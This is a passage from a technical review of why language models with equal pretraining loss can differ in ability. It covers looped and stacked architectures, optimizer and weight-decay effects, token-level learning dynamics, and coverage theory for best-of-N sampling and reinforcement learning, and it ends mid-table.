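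The last row is the fairest test, because the model had the same architecture, number of parameters and data as the standard model, and its loss was within 0.003 nats of the standard model's. The researchers kept all 24 layers separate but added a term to the training objective that pushed successive blocks of four layers towards the same parameters. The maths score was 7 points higher than the standard model's. But when the added term was a tenth as strong, maths improved by only 2.3 points and the puzzle score fell to 42.5%, below that of the standard model.

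### Plotting scores at equal loss

Looped and ordinary models usually finish training with different losses, so comparing their final scores mixes the effect of that difference with any other effect of looping. Saunshi and colleagues separated the two with a loss-matched comparison. They tested each model every 20,000 training steps from step 120,000, plotted its score against its loss at each point, and fitted a straight line to each model's results. If one model's line is higher, that model scores better at the same loss, so loss alone doesn't determine the score.

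For questions answered from memory, the lines for looped and ordinary models nearly matched when extended to the same range of losses. The looped model's line was higher for questions about a given passage and for maths problems, and the difference was very large on the puzzles. The stacked models showed the same pattern. To test this directly, Saunshi and colleagues used the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer, and stacking helped much more with the passage.

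A likely reason is that the two kinds of task need different resources. A model can answer a trivia question from memory only if its parameters store the fact. Stored facts also help it predict ordinary text, so its loss and its trivia score both depend on how much its parameters can hold. Running the layers again adds no storage, but it can help with the puzzle above. There the model has to find that d equals b and then that b equals 2, and each pass through the layers gives it another chance to take such a step. A one-layer model trained to add 32 three-digit numbers got 0.0% right, while one layer run 12 times got 99.6%, almost as good as 12 separate layers. Repeated layers can therefore solve such problems, but Saunshi and colleagues regard it as an open question why training on ordinary text leads models to use them that way.

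Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, propose an explanation based on the loss landscape. They compared a single layer with the same layer run three times, on short artificial sequences. Both learned the common sequences, but on the hardest 40% the single layer stopped improving early, while the looped one later improved from 44.65% to 54.72%. They conjecture that the single layer settles in a flat valley and stays there, whereas looping creates steep, uneven valleys in which the optimizer bounces between the walls and so keeps moving along the valley floor. This seems to conflict with the idea that flatter is better, although the looped model did finish in a flatter region than it had passed through. The evidence for the conjecture so far comes mainly from toy models.

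Loss-matched plots also have two weaknesses. They compare models in the middle of training, when one may have reached a given loss much earlier than the other. They can also match models that use different amounts of computing. A model that runs its 12 layers twice uses twice as much computing per token as the 12-layer model on the same plot. The stacked models are more convincing on this second point because they used less computing than the standard ones.

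### Changing only the optimizer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, left the architecture alone and changed how the optimizer combines what it learns from different sources. A model with a low average loss may be a compromise, with parameters far from the best setting for mathematics and far from the best setting for code. Or it may be close to both. To see why this could matter, suppose that the loss on each source is a bowl of the same curvature a, and that a new task comes from the same distribution as the K training sources. Then

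expected task loss = training loss + (a ÷ K) · σ²

where σ² measures how far apart the best settings for different sources lie. With equal training loss, the model with the smaller σ² should do better on the new task.

Nexus is meant to bring these settings together by favouring updates that reduce the loss on several batches of text at once. The researchers added it to AdamW, a standard optimizer, and trained models with 3 billion parameters. Loss was 1.606 without Nexus and 1.602 with it, while average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 40.3%. Across five model sizes, the gain grew steadily with size, from 0.8 percentage points for the smallest model to 3.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

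The most striking single result was on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 44% to 59% with Nexus. That gain disappeared under a different learning-rate schedule, where the scores were 60% without Nexus and 59% with it. Average accuracy still improved under that schedule, from 41.0% to 43.4%. The average loss on the benchmark answers was about 0.03 lower with Nexus under both schedules, so that advantage is better established than any one score. The mechanism is less certain, because Nexus should make updates that help with the training text help more with new tasks, but on GSM8K the measured agreement between the two went down.

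The same experiments also provide evidence against this view. Muon, a newer optimizer, reached a lower loss than AdamW and scored higher. But when Chen and colleagues plotted task loss against pretraining loss, the curves for the two optimizers almost completely overlapped, so Muon's benefit came from its lower loss. A new optimizer can therefore improve scores without changing the relation between loss and ability.

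### Models that are easier or harder to fine-tune

Developers may care less about a base model's scores than about how well it learns in post-training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and is commonly set to 0.1. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks that included six sets of reasoning problems in subjects such as maths and medicine.

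| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest loss | Weight decay with best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one. The last group is the clearest case. The model with weight decay of 0.1 had a loss of 2.6088. The versions with 0.3 and 1.0 had higher losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The perplexity of the 1.0 version was about 10% higher than that of the 0.1 version.

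Within each group, models with lower loss still tended to do better, but with at most ten models per group, the correlations are only suggestive. Han and colleagues also caution that for very large models, or models trained on far more text relative to their size, lower loss may help more than easier fine-tuning. They found that stronger weight decay made a text's topic and sentiment easier to identify from the model's representations and reduced overfitting to the training text. Either effect could explain the result, but the experiments don't show which.

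Longer pretraining can improve a base model yet make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an openly published model. The base model improved on every task they tested between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion training tokens. But after both checkpoints were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the later one scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. Its performance was similar to that of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

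The explanation they propose is that a model becomes more fragile as it trains. They prove this for a simplified linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Suppose that someone adds random noise of size γ to the parameters after training. Learning one more feature, of strength s, then changes the loss of the noisy model by at least

(2dγ² − s) · s

where d is the width of the network. The first features are strong, so learning them lowers the loss. Once s drops below 2dγ², each new feature makes the noisy model worse, even though the undisturbed model keeps improving.

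Fine-tuning also moves the parameters, though not randomly as noise does. The researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, and the same fine-tuning did more damage to the models that were pretrained for longer. A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning reduced the damage, but sometimes the models then learned the new task less well.

These small experiments avoid a confounding factor in the OLMo-1B result. The OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from one run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later checkpoint had a lower learning rate as well as more training text. In the small experiments, every model finished with a learning rate of zero. The effect did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, though it may appear at that size after much longer training.

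Liu and colleagues found that longer training helped, which seems to contradict this. Springer and colleagues point out that Liu's models had already reached their minimum loss, whereas models trained on web text rarely do. The two results may agree about flatness, because the damage done by adding small random noise to the weights is roughly proportional to the trace of the Hessian, or to a weighted version of it. With further training, Liu's models became less sensitive to noise and adapted better, while Springer's became more sensitive and adapted worse.

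### Is the relation fixed by the data alone?

The studies in this section that kept the training data the same still found differences in task performance between models with equal loss. Other results conflict with this, because in them the training data seems to determine how loss relates to task performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the architecture barely moved the curve relating the two, and in July 2026 Qin and colleagues found a single curve for models trained on new, repeated and paraphrased text.

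| Study | What differed | When scored | Difference at similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Training length, size or objective | After training a classifier or fine-tuning | Up to about 7 points |
| Saunshi and colleagues (stacking) | How the model grew | Before and after fine-tuning | 8 to 11 points on maths, about none on memory |
| Saunshi and colleagues (similar layers) | Added training objective | Before fine-tuning | 7 points on maths, 1 on memory |
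| Chen and colleagues | Optimizer | Before fine-tuning | 2 to 4 points on average at 3 billion parameters |
| Han and colleagues | Weight decay | After fine-tuning | Order of the models sometimes reversed |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured different things. The single-curve studies scored base models without fine-tuning, so they could not have detected the effects of weight decay or long pretraining on later learning. Most of their tasks were multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, where stacking and looping make little difference. Most of their models also had fewer than a billion parameters, and Nexus had only a small effect at that size. Qin and colleagues did include maths and programming, but they varied the text and model size, not how the layers or optimizer worked.

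Nexus lowered the average loss on benchmark answers by about 0.03. On a similar measure, Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw differences of 0.74 between text collections and up to 0.16 between architectures. An effect of 0.03 would be hard to see on their charts, yet Nexus's came with a gain of several points in accuracy. Both sides can therefore be right, with data having by far the largest influence and the training method adding a smaller one that is concentrated in reasoning tasks.

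These effects are smaller but not negligible. Muon gained 2.3 points of average accuracy by lowering the loss by 0.029, so at that rate the 3.2 points from Nexus correspond to lowering the loss by about 0.04. Stacking had a larger effect: the stacked model with 2 billion parameters had about the same average score as the standard model with 8 billion (32.9% and 32.8%), although its loss was 0.088 higher. The larger model answered far more questions from memory, however, so the two were not equivalent.

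The benefit of Nexus also depends on the training data. As the share of maths in the training text rose from 10% to 70%, Nexus's advantage on maths shrank, while its advantage on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that Nexus works like an automatic change to the data mixture, helping whichever subjects are scarce. If so, the models with equal average loss may still have differed in their losses on particular kinds of text.

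A decisive experiment would be to train several versions of one model, with at least 3 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. The versions would include standard training, stacking, similar layers, Nexus and strong weight decay, each repeated from several random starting points. Every run would complete its learning-rate schedule, so that the comparison doesn't depend on half-trained checkpoints, and the runs would end at several different losses. The researchers would score the models on memory and reasoning tasks, before and after the same fine-tuning. If data alone determines how loss relates to task scores, versions with equal loss should differ no more than repeated runs of the same version do. If they differ by more, the next step is to compare models that match in both average loss and loss on mathematical text. If the gap in maths scores then disappears, it came from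 differences in prediction that don't show up in the average; otherwise it must come from something that neither loss measures.

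## The case that progress sits in a small, hard part of the text

### How an average can hide a gain

To see how much the average loss can hide, divide the validation tokens into slices, such as code and prose, or easy tokens and hard ones. The average loss is then a weighted sum:

L = Σ wₛ · Lₛ

Here wₛ is the share of tokens in slice s, and Lₛ is the average loss on that slice.

Suppose that 2% of tokens have a loss of 5.0 nats and the other 98% have a loss of about 1.94, so that the average is 2.00. If the loss on the hard 2% falls to 4.0, the average falls by only 0.02, to 1.98. If the loss on the other 98% rises by about 0.0204 nats at the same time, the average stays at 2.00.

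The gain on the hard tokens could still matter a lot. When the loss on a token falls by one nat, the right token becomes 2.7 times as probable. If the solution to a problem contains three such tokens, and nothing else changes, the model is about 20 times as likely to write that solution in a single attempt.

Besides this arithmetic, the view that progress is concentrated in a small, hard part of the text requires that later improvements come mainly from tokens that earlier models predicted badly, and that predicting those tokens takes the knowledge and reasoning that benchmarks test. High loss alone is not evidence of either, because some of that loss may be irreducible.

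### The "last bits" argument

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave an early and influential statement of the idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI released GPT-3. He describes what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to about 5 bits, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it to just under 3. At about 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, and from there each further reduction of 0.1 bits is harder to achieve than the last.

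Once a model predicts most text well, its remaining mistakes are rare, and each barely affects the average loss. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to a model's total loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so understanding pronouns lowers the average by only 0.014 bits per character. Other mistakes, such as calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

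Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. He argued that the gap between models and people consists of failures of logic, common sense and insight into other people's motives. He wrote that "the last bits are deepest" and compared them to the decisions in a person's life, where almost everyone handles the everyday ones well but one bad decision among millions can lead to prison.

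He also worried that subtle reasoning might require more text than exists, or that a model might go on absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples persuaded him that neither problem had stopped progress.

The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, agreed that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but objected that we can't infer from this how soon models will gain them. Most of the abilities people care about might appear only with the last reduction in loss, which would be so small that researchers would need vastly larger validation sets to tell it from sampling noise. This also makes the argument weak as evidence, because anyone can claim that a gain exists but is too small to see in the average. Testing the idea requires measuring the loss on individual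 tokens.

### Discrete skills and a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea into a mathematical theory. They assume that predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies with which text calls on the skills follow a power law. The k-th most common skill helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

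pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) ÷ ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all skills, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that every token depends on exactly one skill. Its loss is b until the model learns that skill, and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills has an average loss of

Lₙ = a·(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b·(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals

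Lₙ = a + (b − a)·(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Replacing the remaining sum with an integral gives

Lₙ ≈ a + [(b − a) ÷ (α·ζ(α+1))] · n^(−α)

This has the form of the usual scaling law, with a as the irreducible loss and the number of skills as the resource. Each new skill suddenly lowers the loss on its own tokens, but the average loss falls smoothly because it combines thousands of these drops.

The theory also connects skills to model size and data. If each skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N ÷ C skills, and the removable loss falls as N^(−α). If a model needs τ examples to learn a skill, then with D training examples it learns every skill up to the one for which D·pₙ = τ. The removable loss then falls slightly more slowly, as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this reasoning to repeated text. In its account, more passes over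 the same documents supply no new rare skills, so parameters and unique text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn.

Michaud and colleagues measured α at 0.083 for one family of language models. The table shows what the theory implies for that value.

| Skills learned | Removable loss still left | How often text uses the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 1 token in 150 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 1 token in 22,000 |
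| 100,000 | 37% | 1 token in 3.3 million |

Learning the 1,000th skill lowers the average loss about 1/147 as much as learning the 10th. Halving the removable loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. A model can therefore learn many skills while its loss curve looks almost flat. Its score on a benchmark would jump if the benchmark depended on a single rare skill or on several skills learned at about the same time, and would improve gradually if the skills were learned far apart.

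The table also shows that the hard part of the text is large in this theory. After the model has learned 1,000 skills, 54% of the tokens still depend on skills it lacks. Any one new skill, however, affects only a small share of the text.

The theory also doesn't explain by itself why models with equal loss get different scores. If all models learn the skills in the same order, two models with the same loss have the same skills, which fits the view that loss tracks ability. Models with equal loss can have different abilities only if the order varies. A model that lacked the 10th skill could reach the same loss as one that had it by learning about 147 more skills from around the 1,000th place, and would then do much better on some benchmarks and worse on others. Different training data could change the order by making different skills common. The theory leaves open whether a different architecture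 or optimizer could also change it.

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues created 500 small puzzles. Solving each one meant working out whether the number of ones at three particular places in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. They trained small neural networks on a mixture in which the puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. Loss on a typical puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. Because the researchers designed the data to meet the theory's assumptions, the experiment can't show that ordinary text meets them.

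### The losses on ten million tokens

For ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues used seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. They recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million test tokens. The value of 0.083 for α comes from the six smaller models, because the largest did not fit the trend.

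Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but these easy tokens contributed little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), meaning the model gave the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. This confirms that most of a model's loss comes from hard tokens, but it doesn't show that the improvement does too, because some of those tokens may be unpredictable.

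Michaud and colleagues then tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills, and that the loss falls a little when the model learns each one.

This explanation preserves the theory but makes it harder to test, since a gradual curve could consist of many small jumps or of none. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had no repeated training runs at each size to compare, so even the sudden drops could be noise.

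They also searched for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those whose predictions would improve with similar parameter changes. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicts −1.08.

The researchers put the uncertainty in that slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory. But the test is weak, because that uncertainty is more than twice α. Taken at face value, a slope of −1.24 would mean that halving the removable loss takes only 18 times as many skills, rather than 4,200 times as many.

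Later work has found other problems with the theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the theory typically treats skills as independent, leaving out how they build on one another, and that the groups researchers find often don't match skills a person would recognise. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

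Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes hidden in gradual loss curves. Their method finds directions in parameter space along which the loss has high curvature, then estimates how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each direction. They tested it on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the answer digits by their loss curves alone, they could separate the digits only by position. With the new method, they also found the skill of carrying a digit. A smooth loss curve on a single token can therefore hide the learning of a distinct skill, at least on a task this simple.

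### When models learn each token

The largest token-level test is *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and two universities. They considered three possible reasons why average loss follows a power law. The loss on each token might itself follow a power law, the optimizer might produce the power law, or each token's loss might drop within a fairly short period, at different times for different tokens.

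They carried out more than 110 training runs, which fall into three sets:

- **Training time.** They followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.
- **Amount of data.** They trained a model with 290 million parameters 50 times, on between 1 billion and 35 billion tokens.
- **Model size.** They trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each.

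The largest models therefore saw far less text than the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

For each validation token i, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss:

ℓᵢ(a) ≈ ℓᵢ,after + Δᵢ · [1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))]

Here a is the training time, amount of data or model size, and σ is the S-shaped function. The loss starts on a high plateau and falls by Δᵢ to a lower one, ℓᵢ,after. The learning time τᵢ is the midpoint of the drop, and λᵢ is its steepness. The researchers also allowed curves that rise, since models sometimes get worse at predicting a token.

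When they lined the curves up by learning time, the drops had very similar shapes. What differed was when they happened. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later on, and the distribution of learning times roughly followed a power law. The speed at which the average loss falls is then approximately

−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(a − τ) dτ

where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times and g is the typical token's rate of improvement around its own learning time. In words, the average falls quickly when many tokens are dropping at once, and slowly when few are.

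This formula closely reproduced the measured curve in all three sets of runs. It also worked for a 19-million-parameter model under four combinations of training data and tokenizer, where it explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in how fast loss fell.

On this account, loss falls slowly late in training because few tokens are dropping at any one time, though each drop is about as large as earlier ones. The median drop was about 0.8. If every drop were that size, a fall of 0.01 in the average loss would mean that only about 1.2% of tokens had dropped.

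The tokens that models learned late are also of a kind that matters for benchmarks. Models first learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages, then those involving mathematics and factual knowledge, and then those involving question answering, explicit reasoning and code. They learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that depend on distant context later than those predictable from the last few words.

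The close match between the formula and the loss curve is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues calculated the learning times from the same losses that the formula reproduces. Averaging good fits to individual tokens will always roughly reproduce the original average. Fitting an S-curve also gives a "learning time" for a token whose loss fell gradually, with no sudden drop. Wang and colleagues present the curve as a way to extract the main drop from noisy data, which is compatible with the smaller improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw on most tokens.

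Better evidence comes from repeated runs and from experiments that changed the data. In the examples shown, the loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in runs with different random starting points. The timing therefore seems to depend more on the text than on chance in training.

Another test used a small model trained on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The model learned the short expressions first. The average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law. The theory suggests this should happen when hard examples are as common as easy ones.

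Wang and colleagues also used learning times to choose training data. They used a 290-million-parameter model to estimate the learning times of a billion candidate tokens. They then ranked the training samples by the share of their tokens that the model would normally learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They restarted training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. A second version, which kept adjusting the mixture based on how much further each sample's loss was predicted to fall, gave a speedup of about 12%.

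In the arithmetic task, a similar change moved learning earlier without making the individual drops any steeper. The change helped more when it was made later in training. The model reached its target 2.3 times as fast when training restarted at step 100,000, and 5.6 times as fast when it restarted at step 300,000. This is good evidence that learning times help determine how fast loss falls. However, the test on real text used only a small model and measured only loss.

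### Parts of the text that improve at different rates

Tokens can also form slices by subject or by the people who wrote them. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared such slices using 255 models trained on three text collections, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations each. They divided the loss on one slice by the loss on a baseline slice and fitted

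G(F) = γ · F^Δβ

where F is the amount of computing, γ sets the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative, the slice improves faster than the baseline and catches up with it.

On exam questions from MMLU, the harder subjects nearly caught up with the easier ones. For models trained on one of the collections, the loss on humanities questions fell by about 1.55 over this range, from 3.16 to about 1.61. The loss on science and technology questions fell by 0.89, from 2.45 to 1.56. An average over all subjects would therefore have understated the gain in the humanities.

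With each tenfold increase in computing, the gap between Canadian and American written English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The gap with American English widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Sri Lankan English. Across ten countries and regions, models improved faster on the varieties with more English speakers online, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.84. Models therefore don't always improve more on harder text, and the amount of similar text in the training data seems to matter as well.

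One result from Held and colleagues fits the theory of discrete skills poorly. When they trained a model with 40 million parameters on more and more text, it improved on all the varieties of English together and the gaps between them hardly changed, but the gaps shifted when they made the model larger. If more data and more parameters both carried a model further along the same sequence of skills, both should have shifted the gaps. The comparison used very small models, so it is a reason for caution more than a refutation.

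### From token losses to task scores

These studies explain the shape of the loss curve much better than they explain benchmark scores. Michaud and colleagues did not score the Pythia models on any tasks, and Wang and colleagues used only loss to evaluate models on real text. Held and colleagues found that loss on MMLU questions predicts accuracy on them, including for models from other developers, but they measured loss on the benchmark itself rather than on the hard-to-predict part of ordinary text. They add that the relationship between loss on ordinary text and usefulness is understudied.

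Lower loss on hard tokens may not mean better task scores, because the tokens that models learn late include rare words as well as steps in reasoning and lines of code. A model whose late gains came mostly from rare names would have a lower loss on hard tokens but might be no better at mathematics. Two models with equal average loss could also differ on hard tokens for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

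*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast benchmark accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Its forecasts were better than those from a standard formula based on average loss, so the average discards useful information. This result doesn't establish that the useful information comes from the hard tokens, or that predicting those tokens better raises scores. Testing those claims requires experiments that change which tokens a model learns well and then test the model on tasks. Researchers have done this with Rho-1, a method of training on selected tokens, and with models that start from unusually small parameter values.

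## The case that post-training adds what the loss does not show

### More attempts from the same model

A base model gives some probability to many good answers that it rarely writes. Best-of-N sampling can find these answers without changing the model, by taking N attempts at each problem and having a grader pick the best. If the grader recognises every correct answer, the score is pass@N. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that it needs fewer attempts. Either way, scores can rise while the loss recorded for the base model stays the same.

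The potential gain from post-training depends on how a model's losses are spread across problems, which the average doesn't show. Suppose every problem in a benchmark has only one correct answer, and two models both have an average loss of 4 nats per answer. Model A has a loss of 4 on every answer, while Model B has a loss of 0.5 on half of them and 7.5 on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Problems A solves | Problems B solves |
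|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 10 | 17% | 50% |
| 100 | 84% | 53% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 71% |

B is far ahead with one attempt, but A overtakes it at 39, so models with equal loss can rank in either order. With k attempts, a model has about a 63% chance of finding an answer whose loss is ln k. It nearly always finds answers with much lower losses and rarely finds those with much higher losses. For 100 attempts, ln k is 4.6 nats. All of A's answers have losses below that, while half of B's are well above it.

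### The definition of coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, a different team from the one behind Nexus, turned this threshold into a general theory. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the source of the training data gives to answer y after prompt x, and p(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = Pr[q(y|x) ÷ p(y|x) ≥ N]

where the prompts and answers come from the training source. Despite its name, Cov_N measures misses. It is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better. In the example, take a source that always answers correctly. The ratio is about 55 for all of A's answers, and either 1.6 or about 1,800 for B's. At N = 100, A misses nothing and B misses half. At N = 50, A misses everything.

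The mean logarithm of this ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the model's loss on whole answers minus the irreducible loss. Coverage is the share of answers for which this logarithm is at least ln N. Loss and coverage therefore reflect the mean and the tail of the same distribution.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is sufficient for best-of-N sampling. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M·ln(1/ε), then the average reward falls short of the source's by at most Cov_M + ε. For M = 100 and ε = 0.05, that takes about 600 attempts. Coverage is also necessary in a weaker sense, since for any model there is some task on which N attempts fall short by at least half of Cov_2N. A model with poor coverage could still do well on a particular benchmark, for instance if many different solutions lead to the right final answer. The theory compares the model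 with its training data, so it guarantees little on tasks for which the data rarely contain good answers.

### Why loss misleads, and why coverage improves faster

Low loss does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues show that

Cov_N ≤ KL ÷ (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

But KL here covers the whole answer, so it adds up over tokens. An excess loss of just 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens. For N = 1,000 the bound is then about 1.7, which is useless because the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1.

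Rare answers that never appeared in training cause a second problem. Suppose an outcome occurs once in a thousand cases but is absent from the training data. A model that copies the training frequencies gives that outcome a probability of zero, so its expected loss is infinite even though it misses only 0.1% of cases.

A model's coverage can therefore be much better than its loss implies, and the main theorem in the paper explains why next-token prediction tends to make it so. In simplified form, the bound is

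Cov_N ≲ F ÷ ln N + R

Both F and R shrink as the number of training examples grows. F depends on how many different models training could have produced when small differences count, and R on how many when only large differences count. Neither has answer length as a separate factor. F also shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

Because the loss is logarithmic, when a model gives a training answer 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that answer is ln N nats higher than the true source's. A model with many such answers would fit the training data worse than the source, so a procedure that picks the best-fitting model would reject it. The proof assumes that the procedure finds the best-fitting model and that some available model matches the source exactly. For a simplified linear model trained with plain gradient descent, the bound does depend on the length of the answer, but limiting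 the size of each update removes that dependence.

### Choosing a checkpoint

To test whether choosing a model by its loss could lead to the wrong choice, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data used only one. A rule based on odd and even numbers determined that path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. The models could not tell the two kinds of graph apart.

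As the model was fine-tuned on this mixture, its KL divergence fell steadily, but its coverage improved and then got worse. The checkpoint that scored best with many attempts came partway through training, when the model had learned both kinds of graph about equally well. After that, it got better on the common kind and worse on the rare one. KL and coverage predicted scores about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor when it had many. In a second experiment, the final KL grew in proportion to path length, while coverage hardly changed.

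Nobody can calculate coverage for ordinary text, because the true probabilities q are unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. It compares each checkpoint with every other one, counts the validation answers that the other makes at least N times more probable, and selects the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. On the graph task, the selected checkpoint was better over many attempts than the one with the lowest KL. *TailSFT* (2026) uses a simpler substitute, pass@K for a large K. The graph task was designed to make loss and coverage conflict, so it doesn't show how often they conflict in real pretraining.

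### When reinforcement learning has something to reward

Reinforcement learning also needs coverage, because it can reward only answers that the model produces. If training samples eight attempts per problem, model A from the example gets at least one success on about 14% of problems. Model B almost always gets at least one on the half of the problems it finds easy, but does so only 0.4% of the time on the hard half. B would probably improve quickly to near 50% and stall there, while A would start slowly but could keep improving.

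In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation.

| Model | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

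The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. After the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model until it produced the quotation 8% of the time, the same reinforcement learning raised the rate to 92.5%. This makes it fairly clear that the starting probability caused the difference.

On one competition maths problem, a model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10% when training rewarded only the final answer, and to 92% when a language model gave partial credit for five intermediate results. Clay and colleagues conclude that such detailed rewards can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. The maths result only weakly supports this, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. A version they had trained to avoid the right answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although it recovered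 some of the intermediate steps.

The theory is also less complete for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N sampling. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-N always samples from the base model, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a model that keeps changing. A model that starts with good coverage may therefore lose it during training.

### New ability or easier access

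Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to reach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on maths, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem in maths. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

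The table follows one model with 7 billion parameters through training on competition maths. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
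| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

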